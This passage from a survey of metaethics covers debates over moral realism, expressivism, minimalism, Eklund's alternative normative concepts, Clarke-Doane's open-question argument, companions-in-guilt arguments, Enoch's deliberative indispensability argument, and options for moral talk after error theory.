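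### Dunaway on what is fundamental

Billy Dunaway looks for the difference in metaphysics instead of in theories of meaning. Dunaway, in *Realism and Objectivity*, tries out three familiar definitions of realism, partly on cases outside ethics:

- **Existence.** A subjectivist who thinks that being wrong is just being disapproved of can agree that wrongness exists, since people do disapprove of things. But hardly anyone would call this view realism.
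- **Independence of minds.** A behaviourist who says that pain is only a disposition to wince and groan seems to be an anti-realist about pain. But on their view pain depends on behaviour, which is not mental, so this definition makes them a realist.
- **Being absolutely fundamental.** Someone who identifies pain with a state of the brain seems to be a realist about pain, but brain states are not fundamental, since they depend on physics. Railton's naturalism about ethics would fail for the same reason.

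Dunaway proposes to define realism using degrees of fundamentality. Pain is a fairly unified kind of thing if it is a brain state, but it is less fundamental if it is a long list of ways to behave. A realist about a subject takes it to be more fundamental than rival views do. In *The Metaphysical Conception of Realism* (2022), Dunaway compares "realist" to "loud". A coffee grinder is loud next to crickets but not next to train whistles, and whether a view counts as realist similarly depends on which other views we have in mind. This explains why someone who identifies the number 2 with a brain state seems to be an anti-realist about numbers, although the same move makes someone a realist about pain.

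Quasi-realists have shown that they can accept the existence and independence of normative facts, but Dunaway thinks realism is at its core a claim about how fundamental those facts are. Fundamental facts help to explain other facts. So if Gibbard explains normative thought entirely by states of planning, he may already have denied that norms are very fundamental. Dunaway leaves this as a challenge for quasi-realists.

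Gibbard might answer it in the usual quasi-realist way. He could take "reasons are fundamental" to mean that nothing outside ethics explains why suffering counts against an act, and treat this as part of his view about how to live. But that wouldn't show that reasons help to explain what the friend is thinking, which is the kind of explanation Dreier had in mind. (Gibbard has a more radical option, because he came to think that claims about meaning are normative too. If so, minimalism may creep into the explanations of meaning themselves.)

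Making realism relative also has a drawback. Railton's view may count as realist in a conversation about Ayer but not in one about Enoch. Philosophers may well use the word this way, but then "Is Railton a realist?" has no answer until they say which views they are comparing.

### Expressivism without minimalism

McPherson thinks that expressivists could avoid all of this by not committing themselves to minimalism. Minimalism is a controversial theory of truth, so anyone who depends on it must also defend it. One difficulty is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the first equivalence applies to that sentence, it is true if and only if it is not true. Many philosophers respond by restricting the equivalence, but it is doubtful that the restricted version captures everything about truth.

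His main argument uses an example from Anscombe. A shopper goes round a supermarket with a list, and a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The shopper puts butter in his cart because "butter" is on his list, while the detective writes "butter" because there is butter in the cart. Beliefs work like the detective's list, and on an expressivist view normative judgments work like the shopper's.

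We can define a stronger kind of truth, on which a sentence is true only if it expresses a state like the detective's list and things are as that state represents them. If expressivism is right, no normative sentence is true in this sense. McPherson conjectures that if we explained this sense to people who say "it's true that Ana ought to go", many would say it was what they meant all along. In that case, minimalism would let people keep saying such sentences but wouldn't preserve what they think when they say them. Similarly, the proposal that "God exists" expresses awe might explain why the sentence sounds fine, but it would be a poor account of most believers, who say it because they think there is a God.

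McPherson suggests that expressivists could treat the belief in moral truth as a natural mistake. People need to reason with normative sentences, as in "if Ana promised, she ought to go", so they give these sentences the same form as descriptions. Children learn the word "true" mostly from descriptions, and the simplest rule they can pick up is that it applies to every declarative sentence. They then extend it to "Ana ought to go", just as they extend it to "this sentence is not true". McPherson doesn't insist on this explanation, and claims only that expressivists don't need to settle on a theory of truth.

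An expressivist who took this advice could easily say how they differ from realists, since they could again deny that there are normative facts. But Ana's friend would have to say that Ana ought to go and that this isn't true, which is very odd. The advice would also bring expressivism closer to error theory, because most people would be making a mistake whenever they called such a claim true, even though the friend would make none in saying that Ana ought to go. And the conjecture about what people mean is empirical, so a survey could undermine it.

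### Parfit's agreement with Gibbard and Railton

In 2017 Peter Singer published *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a collection of essays on Parfit's work, and Parfit replied in the third volume of *On What Matters*. Parfit was "deeply worried by disagreements" with people who seemed as likely as he was to be right, because he thought such disagreements gave him reason to doubt his own view. In the second volume he had suggested that some of his opponents lacked the concepts they needed to disagree with him. In his reply he said that he had misunderstood Railton and Gibbard, and that the three of them had resolved their main disagreements.

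The agreement depends on what Parfit calls properties in the *description-fitting* sense. Suppose a naturalist thinks that what Ana ought to do is whatever best serves the people who rely on her. Railton would say that "being what Ana ought to do" and "being what best serves those people" could be two descriptions of one property. Parfit had insisted there must be two properties. In the description-fitting sense there are two, because the descriptions give different information. Railton was happy to accept this, since he already spoke of concepts with different "job descriptions" that a single property might fill.

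Each of them made some concession:

- Parfit accepted that Gibbard's approach can explain much of our normative thinking, at least in part. He also stressed that his normative properties were not weighty additions to reality.
- Railton accepted that there are distinct normative properties in Parfit's sense, while still holding that normative properties, in his own sense, are natural. The publisher's description of the book, on Schweitzer Online, says that he "widened his view".
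- Gibbard accepted that there are irreducibly normative truths. He was even content to call them "non-natural", as long as this didn't mean that a non-natural realm explains anything.

The agreement may be shallower than Parfit hoped. Gibbard suspected that Parfit's "property" in the description-fitting sense was what Gibbard would call the *concept* of a property, and that by a "fact" Parfit meant a true thought. Gibbard and Railton had always believed that normative concepts differ from natural ones, so on this reading they conceded very little, and the question of how many properties there are remains open for anyone who meant "property" in a weightier sense. Gibbard also complained that Parfit hadn't said when two description-fitting properties are the same.

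Parfit wanted Gibbard to add that when we express a view about what matters, we also claim to be "getting it right". Many realists would think this a large concession, but a minimalist can make it without giving anything up, because anyone who says that Ana ought to go will also say that it is right to think so. So it isn't clear whether Gibbard would be accepting what Parfit wanted him to accept. This is the problem of creeping minimalism again.

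According to the publisher's description, the convergence "supports the view that these meta-ethical theories are true". The convergence would be good evidence if three people had reached the same conclusion separately, but it is much weaker evidence if they got there by looking for readings of each other's words that all of them could accept.

Still, Parfit and Gibbard seem to agree about something important. If Gibbard understands him correctly, Parfit doesn't think that non-natural truths explain anything, so they fall on the same side of Dreier's test. This fits Tiefensee's conclusion that relaxed realists need some form of expressivism. Enoch could not join Parfit and Gibbard's agreement without giving up his account of what "wrong" refers to.

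### Existence and explanation

For anyone who accepts minimalism, "are there normative facts?" is no harder to answer than "ought Ana to do anything?", and only error theorists will answer no. To that extent, minimalists have removed ontology from the dispute. Gibbard and Enoch still disagree about whether we need normative properties to explain what people mean by "ought". This question bears on what exists as well as on language, since we often believe in things because they explain something, as with Thomasson's mice in the pantry. If we need a normative property to explain the meaning of "ought", we have a reason to believe in it that the minimalist's equivalences cannot provide. If we don't, "there is such a property" may be another way of saying that Ana ought to go, in which case Mackie would have no strange entity to object to.

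So the dispute is about ontology again, now as a question about explanation. Enoch has to say what the property explains that planning does not. The property can't explain the friend's behaviour, because Enoch agrees that it has no effects. His best answer is that the property explains why the friend is thinking about what Ana *ought* to do, and not about something else that could have guided people's actions just as well.

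## If two communities had different concepts of "ought", could one be right?

Suppose a community uses ought* to decide what to do, where ought* is the alternative normative concept on which Ana is to take the ticket instead of helping Ben. A realist will want to say the community is making a mistake. But if everything its members say with their own word is true, it is hard to see what the mistake could be.

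### Moral Twin Earth

The problem grew out of a debate about how words come to refer to things. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. People there call it "water". Their word seems to refer to XYZ and ours to H₂O. A causal theory explains this difference by holding that each word refers to the stuff that regulates its use. If a visitor from Twin Earth looks at a glass of H₂O and says "that isn't water", she isn't contradicting us.

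Richard Boyd, a naturalist about ethics, thinks moral words refer in a similar way. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1991 with a thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth, which Väyrynen describes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Like us, people there use "good" to evaluate acts and institutions, and they normally act on these judgments. But suppose we apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness overall, while they apply it to whatever they can will as a universal law. An Earthling says it would be good to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a Twin Earthling says it would not. On the causal theory, they are talking about different properties, so both could be right. Horgan and Timmons think the two speakers plainly disagree, and conclude that the causal theory is wrong about "good".

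Väyrynen replies that this objection leaves out a condition of Boyd's theory, that a word refers to a property only if its users tend to form more true beliefs about that property over time. If people on the two planets converge in their views as they reason, the theory implies that they were discussing the same property. If they never converge, even without bias, either "good" plays a different role on each planet, or people on one planet started with many more false beliefs or use less reliable methods. Väyrynen thinks it is no longer obvious in any of these last three cases that the two words have the same reference.

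This is less convincing for planets that never converge. Each could get steadily better at recognising its own property while still using "good" to decide what to do, and that shared use makes the speakers seem to disagree. But apparent disagreement is weaker evidence than Horgan and Timmons need, since people can disagree while meaning different things, as Plunkett and Sundell argued. Others doubt that our intuitions about such cases are reliable at all, and Horgan and Timmons reply to them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

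### Eklund's further question

Matti Eklund's version of the problem arises even after we have settled what every word refers to. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, introduces it with an oracle who seems to confirm realism. The oracle tells you that there are mind-independent normative facts, that nearly all your normative beliefs are true because of them, and that these claims are meant in more than a minimalist sense.

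Then you meet the Others, Eklund's name for a community that uses alternative normative concepts. You tell one of them that what she did wasn't good. She agrees, but replies that it was good*. As with reasons and counter-reasons, each of you can match the other's criticisms, and neither has said anything false. McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

One could simply accept that Ana ought to help Ben and ought* to take the ticket, and that she just has to pick one. Eklund's *ardent realist* can't accept that, because ardent realists think that "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting". They believe there is a further question about which concept to go by, and that it has an objective answer.

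But the further question is hard to state. If we ask which concept we *ought* to go by, the answer is presumably "ought", and if the Others ask which one they *ought\** to go by, the answer is presumably "ought\*". Asking a descriptive question instead, such as which concept picks out the more fundamental property, seems to change the subject.

Whether one community is right is also a separate question from which concepts would be useful to have. Eklund notes in *Reply to Critics* that a utilitarian might believe people would be happier if nobody thought in utilitarian terms. This utilitarian would still hold that utilitarian concepts pick out what really matters.

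So ardent realists seem to have to either accept that there is no further question, which means giving up ardent realism, or say that there is one but nobody can express it. Eklund finds the idea of an inexpressible question hard to accept. If we can't think the question, we don't understand what the ardent realist is proposing, and if we can, we need to know why we can't put it into words.

### Making both words refer to one property

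Ardent realists could avoid this choice if the Others were impossible. Perhaps any two concepts that guide action in the same way have to apply to the same acts. Then some of what the Others say, or some of what we say, would be false.

One way to get this result is *reference magnetism*, the idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others because they are more natural, or closer to the basic structure of reality. Our "ought" and the Others' "ought\*" may both refer to such a property even if it only roughly fits how each community uses its word.

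Eklund thinks that this would make the words refer to the same property for the wrong sort of reason. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word picks out a more natural property because all the foods that community likes contain the same chemical element. We would not conclude that this community has better taste. Similarly, a capricious god might make every word with the role of "ought" refer to the same property. The Others would then be impossible, but this would give nobody a reason to act on the god's choice.

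A more promising suggestion is that the practical role of "ought" fixes its reference. Philosophers often make a similar claim about "and". We can infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and each of them from "P and Q". Given these rules, "and" can arguably mean only one thing. Eklund calls a concept *referentially normative* if its role in guiding action similarly determines what it refers to. An ardent realist doesn't need our own "ought" to be such a concept, as long as some possible concept is.

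The comparison with "and" also suggests a difficulty. The rules for "and" cover both when to accept a sentence and what to infer from it. The role Eklund has in mind is mostly about how a judgment leads to action. That role alone doesn't seem to favour helping Ben over going to the concert, since people can act on either judgment.

Even if a concept's role fixes its reference, Eklund sees a further problem, which he calls the embarrassment of riches. The Others might use a concept with a slightly different role from ours, perhaps because they connect it with shame where we connect "ought" with guilt. Each role could then fix a different reference, and we would again have to ask which concept to go by.

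### McPherson's defence of ardent realism

McPherson thinks Eklund is wrong to suggest that ardent realists should rely on the idea that a word's practical role fixes its reference. A word could work like "and" until a certain date and like "or" afterwards. Its rules would fix its meaning, but nobody would say that reality favours using it. Scanlon, a relaxed realist, could also accept that practical role fixes the reference of "reason". He would then avoid the problem posed by the Others without being an ardent realist.

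McPherson starts instead by distinguishing kinds of norm. A move may be one I ought to make by the standards of chess but ought not to make by the standards of etiquette, because it would humiliate my opponent. This doesn't threaten realism, and chess players don't worry that reality might favour crazyhouse, a chess variant. But what I *really* ought to do is supposed to have authority over my decision, and McPherson thinks it makes no sense to imagine that two standards with that authority could conflict.

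He can therefore restate ardent realism without the metaphor of reality favouring things. The restated view is that some ways of acting have an authoritatively normative property that counts for them, while competing ways of acting have no such property. The ways of acting that have it also have no authoritatively normative property that counts against them.

Eklund anticipated this kind of reply. The Others can say that their property is authoritative\*, so we have to ask what is so special about being authoritative. McPherson answers that an authoritative property just is one that is objectively special in this way. If our property and the Others' were perfectly symmetrical, a being who knew everything would have no basis for preferring either, so neither would be authoritative. Anyone who insists on the symmetry therefore denies that there are authoritative properties, which is "an old-fashioned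 nihilism" that realists already knew they had to answer.

McPherson seems right that an ardent realist need not accept Eklund's description of the case. Eklund asks us to imagine two concepts on a par, but the ardent realist disputes that any rival is on a par with "ought". Eklund's complaint, though, was that we don't know what it means to call one concept privileged, and "authoritative" is another normative word. He adds that McPherson's analysis of the authoritative "ought" relies on practical role. On that analysis, roughly, I ought to do whatever I must do to succeed at choosing non-arbitrarily. Eklund says the concept would be no use to an ardent realist if a causal story determined which acts it applied to.

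McPherson himself has since helped to raise a worry about the word "authoritative". McPherson and Plunkett (2024) discuss, but don't endorse, a possibility they call Discord, on which the word has several equally good candidate meanings and the norms they pick out can conflict. If Discord is true, the symmetry returns even without the Others, because Ana's own idea of what she really ought to do would have several meanings, which could require different actions.

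### Williamson's cheap realism

Timothy Williamson comes to the topic from logic and the philosophy of language, and thinks realists have been far too anxious. Williamson (2025), in *Good as usual*, argues that norms and values are much like other features of reality and that we can know and describe them in similar ways. He had made the case for realism in a paper for a handbook, *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (Williamson 2021), which runs roughly as follows:

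1. "Four good nurses helped" combines a number word, a normative word and a descriptive word. A theory of meaning has to cover the whole sentence, so it should treat "good" much like any other adjective.
2. The best-developed theories assign a property to every predicate. An object has that property in exactly the possible situations in which the predicate is true of it.
3. These theories place no further demands on properties, which don't have to be fundamental or cause anything.
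4. So "is wrong" stands for a property, just as "is a nurse" does. And for any normative sentence, either that sentence or its negation is true.

Williamson also thinks that predicates stand for the same property if they necessarily apply to the same things, and he takes a similar view of facts. Suppose that torturing people for fun is necessarily wrong. Then the fact that it is wrong is the same as the fact that 7 is prime, since both hold in every possible situation. Williamson calls this "strange, but true". Nobody thinks that anyone's attitudes make 7 prime, so realism follows. If there is anything queer about moral facts, it must come from the words we use to state them.

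Williamson thinks error theorists contradict themselves when they deny that torture is wrong. If it is not true that torturing for fun is always impermissible, then such torture is sometimes permissible, which is also a moral claim. The error theorist can reply that "permissible" means more than "not impermissible". A landslide, for example, isn't impermissible, but nobody has permitted it. Williamson's argument is therefore less decisive against error theorists than he suggests, though it gives them a reason to explain how moral words work in ordinary sentences.

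Williamson's answer to Sharon Street bears more directly on the Others. Street considers two communities whose attitudes lead them to use "good" for different natural properties, N and N\*. She says that a view on which both speak truly is not really realist, because neither community would be making a mistake. Williamson replies that both could be stating truths that don't depend on their attitudes. If we had used "2" to mean what we now mean by "3", "E = mc²" would have expressed something false, but physics would not have depended on us in any interesting way. Likewise, people on Twin Earth say something true about XYZ when they use the word "water".

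Williamson accepts that value words may turn out to be parochial, picking out something of merely local interest. When a leopard catches an impala, that is bad for the impala and good for the leopard. Both descriptions are true, they don't conflict, and what nourishes a leopard doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

If realism requires only that some normative claims are true independently of attitudes, Williamson's reply to Street succeeds. But it also shows how little that kind of realism requires. An ardent realist worried about the Others won't be reassured to hear that we are related to them as the leopard is to the impala. Williamson allows that morality may aspire to something more universal, and he thinks nothing about evolution rules this out, but he doesn't argue that we have already achieved it.

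### Clarke-Doane's new open question

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, agrees that realism is easy to establish and says this is why it is disappointing. Realists wanted normative facts to settle what to do, and he thinks no fact can.

G. E. Moore argued that however we describe an act in natural terms, we can still ask whether it is good. Clarke-Doane extends this "open question" argument to normative terms themselves. Suppose that in some situation we ought to kill one person to save five. We can stipulate that this is true in any sense of "ought" we like, and that killing the one is also rational, good and what we have most reason to do. On Williamson's theory every predicate has its property, so there is also a property that goes with "ought\*", and we ought\* to let the five die. Now imagine a traveller who knows all the truths of both kinds:

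| What the traveller asks | Answer in our terms | Answer in the rival terms |
|---|---|---|
| Is killing the one required? | She ought to kill | She ought\* not to kill |
| Which concept should guide her? | She ought to go by "ought" | She ought\* to go by "ought\*" |
| What does rationality demand? | It is rational to kill | It is rational\* not to kill |

The traveller has every answer but still has to decide whether to kill the one person. Clarke-Doane stresses that this problem does not depend on what words mean. Even if an expert could prove that both communities use "ought" to refer to the same property, the proof would not help someone decide whether to kill.

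He considers four objections:

- **Motivation.** Many realists hold that people can know what they ought to do without being moved to do it, so perhaps the argument asks too much of normative knowledge. Clarke-Doane replies that he is asking what settles deliberation, which is different from what motivates. A weak-willed person can be motivated to do something they have decided against.
- **Naturalness.** Perhaps the property that goes with "ought" is more natural than its rival. If "natural" isn't a normative word, this is as irrelevant as the chemistry of tasty food. If it is, then the rival property is natural\*, and we are back where we started.
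- **Sparse properties.** Williamson could deny that there is any property for "ought\*" to stand for. Clarke-Doane answers that we could still ask whether to be guided by the one property that remains. To decide whether to save a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can reach him, but not also that it would be good to save him. He quotes Simon Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".
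- **Identity.** Perhaps asking whether to kill the one just is asking whether we ought to, so that knowing the answer settles the matter. Clarke-Doane asks what "settles" means here. If it stands for a factual relation, there is a rival relation, settling\*, and we have to choose between them. If to say that the matter is settled is to express a commitment, he agrees that the questioning stops, but then a commitment has stopped it and not a fact.

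The identity objection is the strongest. If someone asks the time, the fact that other people keep time\* by a different clock doesn't leave the question open. A realist can likewise say that the true answer to the traveller's question is that she ought to kill the one, and that facts about ought\* answer a different question. If she says she knows all that and is still wondering *whether to do it*, it isn't clear that she lacks an answer to anything. She may just not have decided. Clarke-Doane comes close to saying this when he calls settling what to do an act. But realists can concede that knowing a fact is not performing an act. Enoch says that normative facts are for deliberating and deciding, which could mean only that they are the right facts to decide by. The argument is a bigger problem for the ardent realist, who has to explain what makes them the right facts without simply using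 our own word "right".

### McGrath's reply

Clarke-Doane first gave the argument in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). Sarah McGrath responded in *Starry, Starry "Right"* (2025), and Clarke-Doane answered in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), written for the same symposium.

McGrath points out that some facts do seem to settle similar questions, as when knowing what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that what we ought to expect doesn't follow from what will happen, just as no other "ought" follows from an "is". He compares this to drawing a conclusion from premises. Some logicians reject the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q", because they think a claim can be both true and false. Someone unsure whether to follow them could accept both premises and still wonder whether to infer Q.

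That seems to be the wrong answer to McGrath's example. Someone who knows that it will rain on Saturday can hardly still wonder whether to expect rain, because knowing this already involves expecting it. But the example doesn't help realists much, because knowing that one ought to do something doesn't similarly involve intending to do it, unless normative judgments are partly intentions, as Gibbard thinks.

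McGrath also suggests that "ought" may have no rivals. Some philosophers think it makes no sense to suppose that there is a property much like consciousness that some conscious beings lack, and normative properties might be similar. Clarke-Doane returns to the drowning child and replies that even without a rival, we could ignore what we ought to do and attend only to the child. That is true but much less troubling. Someone who jumps in because the child is drowning is doing what she ought to do, for the very reasons that make it so, and faces no conflict like the traveller's.

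Her last suggestion is that we don't need normative theories to decide what to do. We deliberate about the underlying reasons, such as the child's danger, and theories "explain why the things to do are the things to do". Similarly, linguists don't write down the rules of grammar to tell people how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that normative theory would then be no more practical than psychology. This may not matter for Ana, who already has the promise and the sofa in mind. It would matter more to someone choosing between one life and five, because people who agree on all the underlying facts of such a case may still not know which choice those facts support.

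### Do only noncognitivists escape?

According to Clarke-Doane, the argument threatens every view on which normative judgments are beliefs about facts. Noncognitivists deny that they are, and he thinks some noncognitivists avoid the threat because they equate the question of what one ought to do with the question of what to do, and treat the latter as more basic. Weakness of will aside, as Clarke-Doane stipulates, someone who concludes on Gibbard's plan view that they ought to kill the one has no decision left to make. Rival oughts don't arise either, because nobody can both kill the one and not kill the one. Two communities that guide their actions differently have conflicting plans for the same situation, which would also explain why the speakers in Horgan and Timmons's example seem to disagree.

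But cognitivists may be able to do nearly as well. In *Normative Concepts*, Eklund imagines Martians who introduce the word "thgir" for whatever property our "right" stands for, but who never use it to recommend anything. A Martian could know that killing the one is thgir without settling whether to do it. On Williamson's theory, this is the same fact we know when we know that killing the one is right, so the difference must lie in how we use the concept.

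A cognitivist can agree, and add that nobody fully has the concept of "ought" unless believing that they ought to do something normally leads them to intend it. The traveller could not use both "ought" and "ought\*" in this full sense, since she can't sensibly intend both to kill and not to kill. She would use one to decide and the other only to report, as an anthropologist reports a taboo, and her belief would settle whether to kill about as well as a plan would. Clarke-Doane could fairly reply that her habit of acting on the belief settles the question, rather than the fact she believes. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the fact alone could settle it, but a cognitivist doesn't have to think that.

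Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, holds that asking what we ought to do is different from asking what to do. He is a cognitivist about the first question and a noncognitivist about the second, so he can accept that there are truths about what we ought to do and that we still have a decision to make once we know them. This lets him accept Clarke-Doane's conclusion. The two questions have to be the same only for those who want a normative judgment to settle what to do by itself.

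None of this gives ardent realists what they wanted. A decision ends deliberation for the person who makes it, but the Others make decisions too. Gibbard can say that the Others are wrong about what to do, and he will really be disagreeing with them, which is an improvement on each community saying something true in its own terms. But the Others will say the same about him, and he doesn't claim that anything outside both sets of plans makes his correct. Noncognitivists avoid the argument partly because they never claimed that a fact would settle what to do.

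## Could anyone give up normative concepts altogether?

Eklund's Others decide what to do using a rival to "ought". A more radical community might try to manage without any normative concepts. If normative words belong to a framework, keeping them is a practical decision of the kind Carnap described, and it should make sense to decide against them, as physicists could decide against irrational coordinates. But some realists think "reason" and "ought" are different, because people need these concepts even to argue for giving them up.

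### Reasons for belief

Ben sends Ana a photograph showing that his sofa is still on the third floor. The photograph gives her a reason to believe that he needs help moving it, although she would rather believe that his brothers have already moved it. Her reason is categorical because it doesn't depend on what she would rather believe, and this is one of the features that Mackie found strange in moral facts.

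Cuneo (2007), in *The Normative Web*, bases an argument for moral realism on this similarity:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what people have reason to believe.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends moral facts by finding the same alleged fault in facts that hardly anyone wants to give up. In 3:16 AM's *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, Cuneo defends the second premise by pointing to the serious consequences of denying it. If there are no epistemic facts, nobody's beliefs are better justified than anyone else's. Mackie's argument would then give us no reason to believe its conclusion. The conclusion might still be true, but an error theorist couldn't say that we ought to accept it.

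The argument depends on this consequence being hard to accept. In a parallel argument about prudence, Guy Fletcher claims that an error theorist must also deny that anything is good or bad for anyone. But many error theorists would accept that without much regret.

Others reject the first premise. David Papineau compares reasons for belief to reasons in chess. It may be true that you ought to move your queen, but the "ought" has no authority beyond the game. On a view like this, calling the photograph a reason for Ana's belief just means that it makes the belief more likely to be true. Chris Heathwood adds that moral reasons can't be reduced in a similar way. Once we know that the photograph is evidence that Ben needs help, there doesn't seem to be a further question about whether it is a reason to believe so. But we can know that Ana promised and still ask whether she has a reason to go.

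Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, points out that an account of reasonable belief in terms of likelihood may still rely on normative ideas in three places. Anyone giving such an account has to say how likely a claim must be before it is reasonable to believe it. They also have to say which background information counts, and the natural answer is whatever the believer knows or *justifiably* believes. And "likely" may itself mean something like "deserving a reasonable person's confidence".

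Even so, Cowie thinks that companions-in-guilt arguments fail, and he defends this view with a dilemma. If reasons for belief are nothing more than evidence, the error theorist can accept them, but they no longer resemble moral reasons. If they are something more, the error theorist can deny the extra part and keep the evidence.

Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, replies that nobody can coherently deny that there are categorical reasons for belief. He compares the denial to a kind of sentence G. E. Moore noticed, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". It would be absurd for Ana to assert this, but it could easily be true of her if it is raining and she hasn't looked outside. So even if it is absurd to assert that there are no such reasons, it doesn't follow that there are any.

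### Evidence without reasons

Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer accept an error theory of reasons for belief. They say that there is strong evidence for their view but no reason for anyone to believe it. This is less strange than it sounds, because to argue for a conclusion I need true premises that support it, but I don't need to claim that you ought to accept it. If you respond to evidence as most people do, you will probably accept it.

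This reply requires a norm-free account of evidence, so Cowie's three worries apply here too. He also raises a problem about belief. Some philosophers hold that part of what makes a state a belief is that it is *correct* only if it is true, in a normative sense of "correct". If so, anyone who denies all normative facts must also deny that people have beliefs. An error theorist can answer that this sort of correctness is like the correctness of a chess move and has no authority over anyone. But they would then have to show that the standard built into belief lacks such authority.

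Streumer argues that we cannot believe the error theory. Roughly, anyone who believed it would have to think there was no reason to believe it. He thinks this counts in the theory's favour, since we can't treat our failure to be convinced as a sign that the theory is false. Olson thinks we can believe it. If Streumer is right, no argument could lead someone to give up normative concepts *because* they had come to believe that nothing falls under them.

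Cuneo's argument is harder to apply to Gibbard than to error theorists. Cuneo assumes that epistemic facts are as realists understand them. But the serious problems come from denying that any belief is justified, and Gibbard doesn't deny that some beliefs are. He can say that someone who calls a belief justified expresses a plan for what to believe in the believer's situation. Cuneo would need a separate argument against this account.

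### Enoch's argument from deliberation

David Enoch's argument concerns decisions about what to do. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he models it on arguments for the existence of numbers, which say that we should believe in numbers because our best science can't do without them. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, quotes a later version, which runs roughly as follows:

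1. If a project is one that we can't rationally opt out of, and it can't do without something, then we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
2. We can't rationally opt out of deliberating about what to do.
3. Deliberation can't do without irreducibly normative truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

The third premise relies on the difference between choosing and picking. If two of Ben's boxes are exactly alike, Ana just picks one. When she decides whether to go at all, she tries to find out which option has more in its favor. Enoch thinks this makes sense only if there are reasons for her to find. Without normative truths, he thinks, we would lose whatever reason we had to deliberate. This is a different kind of need from scientists' need for sleep.

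To support the first premise, Enoch asks why we are entitled to believe in electrons.

| | Explaining | Deliberating |
|---|---|---|
| The project | Understanding the world | Working out what to do |
| What it can't do without | Whatever our best explanations mention | Normative truths |
| What we may therefore believe in | Electrons, for example | Reasons for action |

We believe in electrons because they are part of our best explanations. But the world might have been one in which good explanations were usually false, so we need to know why we may trust this method. Enoch, drawing on his work with Joshua Schechter, answers that we can't rationally give up trying to understand the world and that this method is our only hope of succeeding. He then challenges his critics to say why a similar answer should not work for deliberation.

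Enoch once defended his second premise by pointing out that we cannot avoid deliberating, but that left him open to his own shmagency objection. He now says that it would be *irrational* to opt out. This answers the objection better, but it makes the premise normative, so an error theorist like Streumer will not grant it.

### Is being indispensable evidence of truth?

McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, attack the first premise. They imagine Hallie, who believes she sounds exactly like the singer Steve Perry when she sings in the shower. Her friends have told her otherwise, and she could hear the difference if she listened. A demon then tells her it will torture every sentient being if she gives up this belief. She now has an excellent practical reason to keep it, but no more evidence for it.

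Enoch's claim is about general methods of forming beliefs, so Hallie is not a direct counterexample to it. But the case supports McPherson and Plunkett's principle that whatever makes a method a source of justification must have some positive connection with truth, and this principle does threaten Enoch's claim. It also gives them an answer to his challenge. Most philosophers who defend the method that leads us to believe in electrons try to show that it tends to lead to truths. Our need to make decisions doesn't have any obvious connection with truth.

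They support this with a case about Sally and Sparky. Sparky is an artificial intelligence with the same evidence, memory and powers of reasoning as Sally, and it accepts the same ethical claims on the same grounds. The only important difference is that Sparky can't deliberate about what to do. The two seem equally justified in their beliefs. But if Enoch is right, Sally's need to deliberate gives her a justification that Sparky lacks.

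Worsnip objects that the parallel between explanation and deliberation is incomplete. People use inference to the best explanation all the time when they explain things, so the method that leads us to believe in electrons is an essential part of explaining. The matching method would be to infer that something exists because deliberation presupposes it. Ana doesn't do this when she decides about Saturday. Only philosophers do, and they could stop and still make decisions just as well.

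A comparison with free will illustrates the objection. Even if Kant was right that Ana can't regard her choice as determined by anything outside her will, her inability isn't evidence about whether her brain obeys deterministic laws.

In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to repair the argument by changing the project to inquiry, claiming that creatures like us have to believe in robust normative facts to inquire successfully. This connects the argument more closely to truth, since inquirers are trying to find things out. But Olson will say that inquirers need only follow the evidence, so Kelley has to show that they can't do this without believing in irreducible reasons.

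### What to do with moral talk after error theory

Suppose that Ana's friend becomes an error theorist about morality. The friend has to decide what to do with sentences like "Ana ought to go". Mackie thought that moral talk reduces conflict, makes cooperation easier and offsets our limited sympathy for others, so there is something to lose by dropping it. Williams, in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism*, sorts the main proposals:

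- **Abolish it.** Ian Hinckfuss thought that moral talk does more harm than good. The friend could say that Ben is counting on Ana and leave it at that.
- **Keep it.** Olson recommends believing ordinary moral claims in daily life and remembering the error theory only in places like the seminar room.
- **Treat it as a fiction.** Richard Joyce recommends make-believe in place of belief. The friend would say "Ana ought to go" much as we say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.
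- **Replace it.** Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge explore using the same words to express attitudes, which would make expressivism true of them from then on. Williams prefers to use them to describe attitudes.

Keeping the beliefs may be hard if Ana asks on Saturday whether it is really *true* that she ought to go. Make-believe avoids that difficulty, but it may have little influence on someone who badly wants to hear the band. Replacement seems more promising, and people other than error theorists might consider it too. In *After Metaethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2025) suggest that someone could defend Korsgaard's constructivism this way. If only constructivist concepts let people see why they must do something hard, that might be a reason to adopt them, even if our current concepts are different.

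### Which "should"?

Anyone who says that we *should* keep moral talk is making a normative claim. An error theorist about morality alone can mean that keeping it would be prudent, or would help us get what we want. But those who answered Cuneo by giving up reasons for belief have often also given up prudential and instrumental norms. Streumer's theory covers moral, epistemic, prudential and instrumental claims, so if it is true, there is nothing we should do about moral talk.

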